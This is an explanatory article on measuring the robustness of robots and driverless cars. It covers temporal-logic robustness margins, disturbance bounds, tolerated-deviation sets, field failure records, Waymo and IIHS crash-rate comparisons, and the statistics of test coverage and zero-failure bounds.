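Suppose the rover has to stay more than 2 metres from every obstacle and come within 1 metre of its goal in 60 seconds. Its log gives these distances, in metres:

| Time (seconds) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
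|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest obstacle | 6.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Obstacle margin (distance − 2) | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Distance to goal | 12.0 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Goal margin (1 − distance) | −11.0 | −9.0 | −7.0 | −5.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.7 |

"Always" takes the lowest obstacle margin, 0.4, and "eventually" takes the highest goal margin, 0.7. "And" takes the smaller of these, so the robustness value of the run is 0.4 metres. The value is positive, so the rover met the requirement. Fainekos and Pappas proved that the rover will also meet the requirement on any other run in which it is always less than 0.4 metres from where it was at the same moment in this one.

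Suppose a second rover never comes closer than 3.5 metres to an obstacle but is still 1.8 metres from the goal after 60 seconds. Its two values are 1.5 and −0.8, so its robustness value is the lower of the two, −0.8. The rover failed, and any run that stayed within 0.8 metres of this one would also have failed. A value of exactly zero doesn't show whether a run passed or failed, because the run lies on the boundary.

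The log has a reading only every 10 seconds. A rover driving at up to 0.2 metres per second can move 2 metres in that time, so it might have come too close to a rock between readings. Fainekos and Pappas show that the verdict also holds between readings if the value is larger than the distance the rover can cover from one reading to the next and engineers tighten the time limits slightly. With a reading every second, that distance is 0.2 metres, so a value of 0.4 would be enough.

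### Metres, seconds and per cent

The second rover's −0.8 is a distance, although the rover failed by missing a deadline. At 0.2 metres per second, it would have needed only 4 more seconds. A rover that had broken down permanently at the same spot would get the same value.

Other researchers measure robustness in time separately, as how far a run could shift earlier or later before the verdict changed. *Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) credits Donzé and Maler with a first attempt at this in 2010, and *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (2021) uses this kind of measure to design controllers. The first rover came within a metre of its goal after about 56 seconds, so it had about 4 seconds to spare. Reporting both "0.4 metres" and "4 seconds" would be more useful than reporting either figure alone.

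Mixing units causes a worse problem. Suppose the battery must also stay above 20%, and its lowest charge during the run was 25%. The margins are 0.4 metres for the rock and 5 percentage points for the battery, so comparing the numbers alone makes the rover seem closest to failing at the rock. In centimetres the rock margin is 40, and the battery seems to be the weak point. Engineers can divide each margin by a reference amount, for example 2 metres and 20 points, which gives 0.2 for the rock and 0.25 for the battery. But the result depends on the amounts they choose. With 1 metre instead of 2, the rock margin becomes 0.4 and the battery again seems to be the weak point.

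Taking the minimum also means only the worst moment counts. A rover that passes one rock at 2.4 metres gets the same value as one that drives among rocks at that distance all day. *A General Framework for Robust Quantitative Semantics of STL* (2026) describes alternatives that average over time, and others that replace the minimum and maximum with smooth functions, which are easier to optimise. But with an average, a long safe drive can offset a collision.

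The rules sometimes underestimate the true distance. In an example adapted from Fainekos and Pappas, a rover on a straight track must always be in range of at least one of two radio beacons. The rover is at kilometre 0. One beacon covers the track from −1 to 2, and the other from −2 to 1. Together they cover −2 to 2, so the rover is 2 kilometres from losing contact. The rules give a separate margin for each beacon, 1 kilometre in both cases, and take the larger, so the result is 1 kilometre. The error is on the cautious side, and it can't happen when a run satisfies a requirement built only from "always" and "and".

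This calculation needs a log and a precise requirement, but no model of the rover's software. Donzé, Ferrère and Maler's *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL* gives an algorithm whose computing time grows only in proportion to the length of the log.

The guarantee covers only runs close to the recorded one, and it doesn't show that the next run will be close. A rover that has only driven in calm weather can have an excellent robustness value. Fainekos and Pappas point out that the guarantee can be extended by bounding how far a disturbance moves the system. If engineers can show that a certain kind of disturbance never moves the rover by more than, say, 0.3 metres, then a robustness value of 0.4 is enough for every run with that disturbance.

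### Small disturbances, small deviations

Showing that a disturbance can't move the rover far takes design as well as proof, and ordinary specifications don't help much. They usually have the form "if the environment meets this assumption, the system gives this guarantee". As *A Science of CPS Robustness* explains, any behaviour satisfies such a specification once the environment breaks the assumption. If the rover's designers promise that it will keep to its path on slopes of up to 20 degrees, it may drive off a cliff on a slope of 21 degrees without violating the specification.

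To rule this out, Paulo Tabuada and colleagues developed input-output robustness, under which the effects of a bounded disturbance stay bounded and eventually fade. For example, let *e* be the rover's distance from its path in metres. Suppose its steering halves *e* every second, while a side wind adds at most 0.1 metres:

*e*ₖ₊₁ ≤ 0.5*e*ₖ + 0.1

After *k* seconds, the distance is at most

0.5ᵏ*e*₀ + 0.1 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) ≤ 0.5ᵏ*e*₀ + 0.2

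The first term is the remaining initial error, which shrinks towards zero. The second term is the lasting effect of the wind. A rover that starts on its path never strays more than 0.2 metres from it, and if the wind drops, the rover is within 0.1 metres of the path after one second and 0.05 metres after two. Since 0.2 is less than the robustness value of 0.4, the rover would still meet its requirement in any such wind, as long as the wind only pushed it sideways from the recorded run.

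A rover that estimates its position by counting wheel turns lacks this property, because each wheel slip adds an error that remains after the slipping stops.

Control engineers have long used a related measure, the stability margin, which is how much stronger or more delayed a controller's corrections could get before the system became unstable. A rover with large stability margins can still pass too close to a rock, because the margins measure distance from instability, not from breaking a requirement.

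Input-output robustness needs a model of how errors develop and a way to measure the size of both disturbances and deviations. The bound then holds for every disturbance up to the chosen size, including those nobody has tried, but it takes work to find and prove, especially for software that makes choices. For example, if a rock lies straight ahead, an error of a centimetre in the rock's measured position may decide whether the rover passes on the left or the right. The two routes can be metres apart, so a small disturbance has caused a large deviation, even though both routes may be good. Engineers can avoid this false alarm by measuring how far the rover is from breaking a requirement instead of how far it is from its usual route.

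*A Science of CPS Robustness* also describes a version without distances, called robust linear temporal logic, which has one value for "true" and four degrees of "false". If a rover must always stay on its path, the mildest violation is straying for a while and then keeping to the path for good. The next is leaving and rejoining the path endlessly, followed by being on it only for a time, and the worst is never being on it. A small breach of an assumption should then lead to at most a small breach of the guarantee. This avoids the problem with units, but the scale is coarse, and straying by a centimetre counts the same as straying by a kilometre.

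### Listing the deviations a system tolerates

For software that exchanges messages, it is often easier to list what can go wrong than to measure it. *A Behavioral Notion of Robustness for Software Systems* (Zhang, Garlan and Kang, 2020) defines robustness as the set of deviations from the normal environment under which a system still has a given property.

Suppose the rover sends pictures to an orbiter, which confirms each one. If no confirmation arrives in time, the rover moves on to the next picture and tries the old one again later. The property is that every picture the rover deletes from its memory reaches the orbiter. Three designs might tolerate the following deviations:

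| When the rover deletes a picture | A picture is lost | A confirmation is lost | A confirmation is late | A confirmation is late and the next picture is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As soon as it has sent it | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| After any confirmation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| After a confirmation with that picture's number | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The rover that accepts any confirmation tolerates each deviation on its own but not the combination in the last column, so testing one deviation at a time would miss this failure. The late confirmation of picture 1 arrives just after the rover has sent picture 2, so the rover deletes picture 2, which never reached the orbiter.

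Each design in the table tolerates every deviation that the design above it tolerates, plus at least one more, so their order is clear. Two designs often can't be ranked this way because each tolerates something the other doesn't. If one rover tolerates lost pictures but not late confirmations, and another the reverse, the choice depends on which deviation is more likely or does more harm.

To calculate such a set, engineers need a model of the system's possible states and steps, a model of its normal environment, and an exact property. The calculation can then cover every combination of events in the models. The computation required grows quickly with the number of components, because ten components with ten states each can have 10¹⁰ combined states. The calculation also misses any event that the models leave out. If they contain no forged confirmations, the result does not show whether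 the system can tolerate an intruder who sends them.

When a deviation can vary in strength, engineers can look for the strongest one that the system tolerates. Bychkov (2026), in *Formalization and quantitative metrics for functional stability of edge computing systems*, does this for small computers that work near the machines they serve, often with unreliable connections. Bychkov gives each function a quality *Q*(*t*) and a minimum acceptable quality, and sorts disturbances into classes, such as overload or lost connections, whose strength is how long they last. A function's tolerance to a class is the greatest strength *a* at which its quality never falls below the minimum.

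This fits the severity curve in *SWIFT*, where the simulated car scored 50.2 when commands arrived 500 milliseconds late and far less when they arrived 1,000 milliseconds late. If the minimum score is 50, the car tolerates a delay somewhere between 500 and 1,000 milliseconds, but if the minimum is 60, it tolerates less than 500. Because the tolerance depends heavily on the minimum, readers learn very little from one without the other.

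Bychkov also defines a weaker property, which lets quality fall below the minimum as long as it recovers in a finite time. This property alone is too weak for a rover, because a rover that missed every communication window for a year would still satisfy it if its radio then recovered. Bychkov therefore also measures how far quality drops and how long it takes to recover.

### Comparing behaviour with and without a disturbance

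Wind and slipping wheels vary by chance, so a rover can behave differently on two runs in the same conditions. Castiglioni and colleagues therefore compare whole distributions of behaviour. They give every state of a system a penalty from 0 to 1, where 0 means the state is exactly as intended. They then simulate many runs with and without a disturbance and measure how much the disturbance increases the penalties.

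Suppose that ten minutes into the mission, three undisturbed runs have penalties of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and three runs in gusty wind have penalties of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5. The method sorts both lists and pairs them in order. The gusty runs are worse by 0.1, 0 and 0.3, so the distance from undisturbed to gusty is the average, about 0.13. Improvements count as zero, so the distance in the opposite direction is 0. The method repeats this at each chosen time and takes the largest result.

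Castiglioni and colleagues demonstrated this on three simulated water tanks joined by pipes. A program controlled two pumps to keep the water at a set level, but water also flowed into the third tank at a rate the program couldn't control. This inflow varied around a fixed average in one version and drifted randomly from step to step in the other. For the third tank, the distance from the steadier version to the drifting one was about 0.15, and the distance back was about 0.02, so the program did worse with the drifting inflow.

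One definition of robustness sets a limit on the size of the disturbance, a time for recovery, and a limit on how much worse the system may behave afterwards. The two limits can apply to different quantities. For a drone, one might limit how far a gust blows it off course and how much extra battery it then uses. *RobTL* (2022) adds a logic for expressing requirements about such distances, in which different disturbances can occur at different times.

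The method requires a simulation of the program and its surroundings, and someone must specify the probabilities of whatever the surroundings may do, such as how the inflow varies. The result is also not a guarantee, because a starting state that wasn't sampled could do more harm. In their example, Castiglioni and colleagues sampled 100 disturbed starting states and took the worst result, which they note gives only a lower bound.

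Comparing two sets of results takes little computing time, but producing them may take a lot. A plan with 1,000 runs from each of 100 starting states requires 100,000 runs. A few short equations describe the tanks, so a computer can simulate them quickly. Each run of the simulated LAAS rover took 20 minutes, so the same plan would take almost four years on one computer.

### Straying from the mission

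A simpler distance is how far a robot strays from the path it should follow. Rüdiger, Wagner and Badreddin (2008), in *Behavior Based Dependability Estimation*, treat a mission as a desired trajectory *w*ₘ(*t*) and the robot's actual behaviour as another trajectory, *w*(*t*). The deviation at time *t* is

*d*(*t*) = 1 − exp(−*a*[(*w*(*t*) − *w*ₘ(*t*))/*w*ₘ(*t*)]²)

Deviation is 0 when the robot does exactly what it should and approaches 1 as the robot strays, and the constant *a* sets how fast it rises. Dependability is 1 minus the average deviation over the mission. For example, if a rover should stay 2 metres from a wall but spends a tenth of its mission at 1.5 metres, with *a* = 4, its deviation during that time is 1 − exp(−0.25), or about 0.22, so its dependability is about 0.98.

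This formula divides by the desired value, so the same error oddly counts for less when the desired value is larger. If the rover should drive 20 metres from the wall, the same half-metre error gives a deviation of only 0.0025. *Dependability of Autonomous Mobile Systems*, published by the same three researchers that year, instead uses a fixed scale for each quantity. It also adds terms for other attributes, such as lateness and how close the robot comes to the edge of a "safe area", beyond which the consequences would be catastrophic.

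Rüdiger and colleagues tested the measure on a simulated robot that had to follow a hallway without hitting the walls, with noise on the wheels to imitate slipping and wear. Dependability stayed above 0.93. Each time the robot strayed from the middle, it also came closer to a wall, so the measure counted the same movement twice. An algorithm on the robot estimated its position and predicted the next step, so a robot could track its own dependability during a mission. The researchers had hoped to compare different robots and missions, but two teams would first have to agree on the weights and scales, which are chosen by the user.

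Averaging over time is a serious weakness in a measure of dependability. If a rover keeps perfectly to its path for 999 seconds and drives over a cliff in the 1,000th, its average deviation is at most 0.001 and its dependability is at least 0.999. The robustness value in temporal logic, which takes the minimum instead of the average, would be negative.

Comparing a robot to one desired path creates a further problem for measuring robustness. A rover that finds a way round an unmapped ridge does what a robust rover should, but it scores lower for leaving its path. Rüdiger and colleagues partly allow for this by basing the prediction on the behaviour with the smallest deviation when several could complete the mission. This helps only if the designers supplied a behaviour that goes round ridges.

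The measure also doesn't distinguish between causes. In the paper's example, a worn wheel can make a train misjudge its position. A steep slope could put a rover just as far off course. Both cases would get the same score, so the measure can't separate fault tolerance from robustness.

### Margins for learned controllers

Learned policies are hard to model, but robustness values and behavioural distances need only recordings of what the robot did, so engineers can calculate them for a neural network as easily as for a program with written rules. They can also use the robustness value to search for failures, a method called falsification. A computer changes the conditions of a simulated run, keeps the changes that lower the value, and continues until the value turns negative. A pass-or-fail verdict can't guide this search because every run before the first failure gets the same result.

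Showing that small changes in conditions will have small effects is much harder. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) proves that a small change in a run can change the robustness value only slightly, provided the basic conditions vary smoothly. The proof does not cover how much the run itself changes when the light or the camera does. The driving model in *GWMDriveVLA* shows why this matters, because it failed suddenly when its images became slightly more blurred. In Bychkov's terms, it tolerated a blur radius of 5 in the scene tested, but its score at 5 gave little warning that it would fail at 6.

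Bychkov's definition also assumes that a stronger disturbance does at least as much harm as a weaker one of the same class. This is reasonable for a lost connection, but a driving policy trained in thick fog and clear air might do worse in light haze than in either. Testers who found that it could drive in thick fog would then be wrong to assume that it could drive in anything thinner.

For policies that use cameras, what counts as a "small" change is also unclear. Moving a camera slightly changes almost every pixel, so the disturbance is large when measured pixel by pixel, though a technician might not notice the movement. A guarantee against slight changes in each pixel would not have covered the camera movements that made UniVLA fail nearly every task in the tests by Fei and colleagues. Engineers would do better to state the margin in degrees or centimetres of camera movement, but they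 then have to simulate the camera's image from each position.

### Does a margin cover only what engineers modelled?

The main objection to all these calculations is that the world can produce disturbances the model leaves out. Rüdiger and colleagues accept a version of this objection. In *Behavior Based Description of Dependability* (2007), they warn that a system that works well in its specified environment may fail in one it was not designed for, and a year later they wrote that a mathematical model deals poorly with changes in the robot or its surroundings. An unmapped ridge is such a change. If the rover's log takes its distances to obstacles from the map, the rover can hit the ridge while its robustness value is still a comfortable 0.4 metres.

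Defenders of calculated margins can reply that the assumptions behind a margin are at least written down. If a rover tolerates side winds of up to 15 metres per second, its operators can compare that figure with weather records and keep the rover parked on windier days. A success rate of 90% "in windy conditions" is much less useful for that decision because it doesn't specify a wind speed.

The reply works for assumptions that somebody thought to write down. It doesn't help with the ridge, because someone who hadn't thought of ridges wouldn't list their absence as an assumption. The classes of disturbance included in a comparison can also change how the designs rank, as they did in Bychkov's case studies, which include a swarm of drones. Bychkov concludes that engineers should fix the classes before they compare designs. This prevents them from choosing classes to suit a favourite design,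 but they could still leave out an important class.

The objection applies less to a margin calculated from the rover's movements than to a list of tolerated events, because engineers don't have to foresee what might push the rover off course. If the rover has 0.4 metres to spare, it will still pass its obstacles safely when a gust, a loose stone or something nobody has thought of moves it less than that from its recorded course. Engineers still have to get the requirement right, including where the obstacles are, and they can't know in advance that an unforeseen push will be small.

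## Do test scores predict behaviour in service?

Engineers can check test scores and margins against how a system performs in service. Early field records showed frequent failures. The LAAS survey of 2005 cited a study of thirteen mobile robots that ran for about 8 hours on average between failures. It also cited RoboX9, a museum guide robot that ran for about 4.6 hours between failures, 96% of which were in software.

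Carlson and Murphy later analysed 24 ground robots, which averaged between 6 and 20 hours between failures, according to Crestani and Godary-Dejean. The most common failures were in the moving parts, such as dirt getting into the gears or tracks coming off their wheels. RoboX9 worked on a museum floor, which is much less damaging to gears than rubble, and this may partly explain why nearly all its failures were in software.

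The time between failures doesn't show how much a failure matters. Two makes of search-and-rescue robot ran for about 6 hours between failures, but one was available 90% of the time and the other only 36%. If a robot works for 6.1 hours on average and then needs *r* hours of repair, its availability is 6.1/(6.1 + *r*). The first make therefore needed about 40 minutes of repair per failure, and the second about 11 hours.

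Failure rates also depend on how closely observers watched the robots. At the World Trade Center site, where the records were detailed, the robots had 1.4 minor failures a minute. Army records show 1.16 failures a day, 95% of which ended the mission. Because the two sets of records mostly cover different kinds of failure, the thousandfold difference in rates doesn't show that the army's robots were that much more reliable.

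### The record of driverless cars

Driverless cars now have a far longer record. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It compares them with all human-driven passenger vehicles on similar streets in the same areas, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
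|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag deploys in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The company calculated these figures itself, but it has published the method in peer-reviewed papers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises one from 2025, which covered 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

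An independent study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same places and years. It found that the driverless cars were involved in 68% fewer crashes per mile of the kind reported to the police. The three researchers work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the study covers about 50 million driverless miles and 222 billion human ones. It also gives an 81% reduction in crashes with injuries, which is very close to Waymo's own figure.

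Teoh and colleagues first had to make the two sets of reports comparable. Throughout the study period, companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, whereas people don't report about half of all crashes. The researchers judged that only 22% of 736 reported crashes involving automated cars were serious enough for a reasonable person to call the police, and the 68% figure depends on those judgements.

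The reduction also varied by city. It was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

A percentage reduction in crashes can depend more on the human drivers' crash rate than on the cars' own. According to Waymo's figures, its cars had similar injury crash rates in Phoenix and San Francisco, at 0.56 and 0.67 per million miles. But the human rate was 1.95 in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so the reduction was 71% in Phoenix and 90% in San Francisco.

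The choice of comparison group mattered less in a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars, which have modern safety aids.

These findings don't apply to other companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that driverless cars from Cruise, a rival company, crashed more often per mile in San Francisco than Waymo's.

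### Why a good record is hard to interpret

A low crash rate can have several causes. A car that goes a week without a crash may have been robust to glare or tolerated a failed camera, or it may not have met any difficult conditions. Waymo's cities get hardly any snow, its published comparison leaves out freeways, and Quartz (2026) notes that its cars use only roads the company has mapped beforehand. The cars can also request help from a remote employee in unusual situations. The crash rate doesn't show how often they do so, or how many would have crashed without that help.

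For cars with a human supervisor on board, people often count how many times the human takes control. These events are called takeovers or disengagements. *Mixed-Effects Model to Assess the Effect of Disengagements on Speed* cites an analysis of 159,840 takeovers and 124 crashes in California's test programme. There were about 1,300 takeovers per crash, so most takeovers can't have been narrow escapes.

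Takeover counts are a poor measure of robustness because they depend heavily on the supervisor and the route. Suppose two identical cars drive the same roads, and a nervous supervisor takes over from one ten times in 1,000 miles while a relaxed supervisor takes over from the other twice. The second car looks five times better. A company can also improve its figures by testing on quieter streets. Worst of all, a car that recognises its own difficulties and asks for help scores worse than one that misses them but hasn't yet crashed. Counting the takeovers requested by the car separately from those the supervisor chose to make, as the Californian analysis recommends, helps with this last problem but not with the other two.

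*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles driven with trained operators on board. It counts simulated collisions as well as real ones, so that crashes the operators prevented are still included. The accuracy of the count therefore depends on the accuracy of the simulations.

### From test scores to a failure rate

A test score and a service record can disagree even if both are accurate. The probability that a system fails in service is a sum over all the situations *s* that it may meet:

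P(failure) = Σ P(*s*) × P(failure | *s*)

How often a system fails in service depends on how often each situation occurs and how often the system fails in it. A robustness test estimates the second factor. The first depends on where the system operates, and the tester usually chooses a different mix of situations. The same weighting changed the coverage figure for the three software modules.

Take two delivery robots, P and Q, with invented failure rates. The testers do a third of their runs in each kind of weather.

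| | Share of test runs | Share of service runs | P fails | Q fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 33.3% | 90% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Rain | 33.3% | 9% | 4% | 5% |
| Low sun | 33.3% | 1% | 6% | 20% |
| All test runs | | | 4% | 8.5% |
| All service runs | | | 2.2% | 1.1% |

P fails half as often as Q in the test but twice as often in service. P is the more robust robot, as the test shows, but its customers mostly need deliveries in clear weather, and Q is better at those.

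One remedy is to build the weights into the test. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, ran two tests on Autoware.Universe, the open-source driving system. The first resembles a human driving test, with 14 set situations, such as another car cutting in. The system fails a situation if it collides in any run. Autoware passed 6 of the 14.

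That result is of little use for predicting crashes on the road. Autoware failed the unprotected left turn, where 2.6% of cases ended in a collision, and failed when a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, where 79% did. Each counts as one failure, and neither percentage measures how often the situation occurs on the road.

In the second test, Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated town. The other vehicles behaved dangerously far more often than real drivers do, and the researchers corrected for this afterwards using a method called importance sampling. Suppose real drivers run a red light in front of the car once in 100,000 miles and simulated drivers do it once in 100. Each resulting crash then counts as a thousandth of a crash. This method requires far less driving and doesn't bias the estimate. Autoware's estimated rate was about 3 crashes per thousand miles, compared with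 3 per million for human drivers in Michigan.

*Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* estimates an accident rate from 118 weighted test cases of 15 seconds each. These total only about half an hour of driving, so the accuracy of the estimate depends almost entirely on whether the weights are right.

### Results that do not carry over

Strigini argues that a system's test score in harsh conditions is not a safe minimum for milder ones, because no single scale of "stressfulness" exists. A system that is available 99% of the time under a benchmark's stresses may be available less often in a place that most people would call less stressful, if that place has more of a stress the system handles badly.

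Benchmark testers also pack a year's worth of problems into an afternoon to try out all of a system's defences. A program that slowly checks and repairs stored data in the background may fall behind at that rate, although it would keep up easily in normal use. If people are part of the system, the pace also affects how tired and alert they are.

Strigini proposes working out, part by part, why a system did well, and building a model that can predict its behaviour under other conditions. For the delivery robots, this means publishing the three separate failure rates for each robot. A buyer who knows the local weather can then recalculate the overall failure rate, which is impossible with only the 4% and the 8.5%.

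### When nothing has failed yet

A perfect score has limits too. If a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. Liu and colleagues also tested a Tesla on a real track, and it passed all ten cases. With *n* = 10, the rule gives an upper limit of 30% on the failure rate (the exact figure is 26%), so a car that fails a quarter of such cases could still have passed all ten. They meant only to show that the test works on a real car.

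A system can pass thousands of tests and still fail often in service. Suppose again that the rover's software survives 10,000 malformed messages without a crash. The upper bound on the probability of a crash is then 0.0003 per message. If such messages arrived once a second in service, the software could crash about once an hour.

The rule also works for miles. Waymo's cars drove 8.6 million miles around Atlanta without a crash that caused a serious injury, a 100% reduction from the human rate of 0.22 per million miles. But the upper bound on Waymo's rate is 3/8.6, or 0.35 per million miles, which is above the human rate. Human drivers would average about two such crashes over that distance, and would have none about 15% of the time by chance. In Los Angeles, the cars drove 67 million miles without such a crash. The upper bound there is 0.045 per million miles, well below the human rate of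 0.15, which is real evidence that the cars have fewer of these crashes than human drivers.

Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to judge fatal crashes separately. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, to take a round number, a fleet would need to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it was no worse. By then the company would have changed the software many times. Waymo pools the miles from all its versions, which is reasonable for measuring the effect of the service so far, but the pooled miles are weaker evidence about the version on the road today.

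The bound also assumes that the trials are independent and cover the same mix of situations the system will meet in service. Repeated drives down the same empty street are not independent, so a thousand of them count as far fewer than a thousand trials.

### Do injected faults resemble real ones?

Fault injection can't show how often faults occur in service, and the injected faults may differ in kind from those that do occur. The kinds of faults in the field records vary so much that no standard set would suit every robot. A set of software errors would suit RoboX9 but would miss most of what stopped the robots in the rubble.

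Strigini adds that injecting internal faults can be unfair. If a team checks its rover's planner so thoroughly that hardly any bugs remain, but doesn't design it to tolerate bugs, the rover will score very badly when testers insert them, even though this weakness may never matter in service.

Strigini also gives the best reply, which is that the unfairness is useful because the team may be wrong about its planner, and injection shows what would happen if it were. Developers also sometimes misjudge what is realistic. The team whose robot arm wrecked its gripper had dismissed the input that caused the damage as implausible. Injected faults are therefore good evidence that a defence works, but without field data to weight them, they are poor evidence of how often a system will fail.

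### Is the list of situations complete?

The sum over situations includes only those that somebody has listed. Strigini gives an example of a failure that nobody would have listed before it was discovered. In the 1970s, engineers developed SIFT, a design in which several whole computers did the same work and voted, so that the system would survive any failure inside one of them. They expected three computers to be enough. Then they discovered that a faulty computer could send different messages to each of the others and so prevent the healthy ones from acting together. Tolerating this might take four computers.

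Tests in which situations arise without being scripted can find some of the missing cases. In the simulated town, Autoware got stuck in a small roundabout when another car edged in at a particular position and made Autoware replan its path. No one had written a test for that, and the developers fixed the fault once they heard of it. However, the simulator can only recombine what its makers put into it, so it will never produce a flooded street unless they included floods.

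A partial answer is to estimate the chance of meeting a new kind of situation. The Good–Turing estimate does this by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If an operator records the main difficulty of each of 500 missions, and 10 kinds of difficulty appear only once, the chance that the next mission brings a new kind is about 10/500, or 2%. Even if the robot always failed in new situations, they would add only about 2 percentage points to its failure rate. The estimate works only while the robot stays in the same sort of place, and it does not measure how severe the failures would be.

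### Is the simulator faithful?

Liu and colleagues checked their simulated traffic more carefully than many testers do. With simulated human drivers in every car, the simulation produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in five years of Michigan records, and the types of crash were similar.

But this check covers only the simulated traffic, not the car's sensors. The researchers gave Autoware the exact position of every object instead of camera and laser data, so its crash rate excludes any crashes that glare, fog or a dirty lens would have caused. They did the same in the track tests, where a real car drove among virtual ones. The match with human crash records also shows only that the simulated drivers behave realistically around other human drivers. Real drivers may react differently to an automated car that hesitates. Liu and colleagues list both the sensor data and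 the human behaviour as open problems.

An imperfect simulator can still be useful, because how faithful it has to be depends on the question. The fault in the roundabout was real, whatever the simulator got wrong elsewhere. And if a system crashes a thousand times as often as people do, an error of a factor of two in the simulator doesn't change the conclusion. The same error could change the conclusion for a car that is about as good as a human driver, which is when a company has to decide whether to remove the supervisor. There seems to be no substitute then for comparing the simulator's predictions with real driving, including in bad weather.

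### What ten companies measure

Most makers of such systems lack data like Waymo's. Ponsard, Chokki and Daune (2026) interviewed ten companies in Wallonia, southern Belgium, for *Industrial Survey on Robustness Testing In Cyber Physical Systems*. Nearly all were small or medium-sized, and they worked in fields such as transport and manufacturing.

Once their systems are in service, the companies most often monitor the logs of the main components, how the system handles wrong inputs and outputs, and uptime. Some also monitor processor load or noise on hardware signals, but few have defined an overall indicator of system health. Their customers tend to ask for availability and response times, and seldom mention standards.

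Between them, the companies had seen every type of failure on the CRASH scale in operation, though only one catastrophic case. Silent failures and failures that are hard to reproduce worried them more than catastrophic ones, because they rely largely on logs to check behaviour and find causes. A program that crashes leaves a record of when and where it happened, but a sensor that drifts, or a program that reports success after losing the data, may leave a log that looks normal. A customer may notice the problem weeks later, when nobody can recreate the conditions. Uptime figures don't reveal these failures either, because the system keeps running.

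Some companies wanted a way to merge logs from different components with consistent timestamps. Small timing errors can affect test results. In the LAAS tests, a delay of a few milliseconds in a log was enough to produce the eleven doubtful verdicts on BIP-B.

None of the ten companies had a specialist in robustness testing. They mostly test near the end of development, with general-purpose tools and their own scripts, on both real and simulated hardware. Ponsard and colleagues found much the same in a Swedish survey of 13 companies from 2016. Ten companies are too few to represent an industry, and most of these had shown interest in the researchers' robustness project, so others may well do less.

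In 2005 the LAAS survey found that robotics lacked a "measurement culture". A good part of one now exists for driverless cars in the United States. Companies have had to report crashes to the federal government since 2021, and Waymo publishes its mileage and a list of its crashes so that others can repeat the calculation. But publishing mileage is voluntary, and IIHS could get it only from Waymo. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, another operator, but without their mileage it could not calculate a crash rate for either. Teoh and colleagues also warn that reading every crash report by hand will not be sustainable as the fleets grow.

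The Belgian companies are further from having one. Logs and uptime can give them the number of noticed failures and the hours of operation, which is enough for a figure like RoboX9's 4.6 hours. To predict how the same product would do in a dustier factory or on a worse network, they would also have to record the conditions in which it worked and failed.
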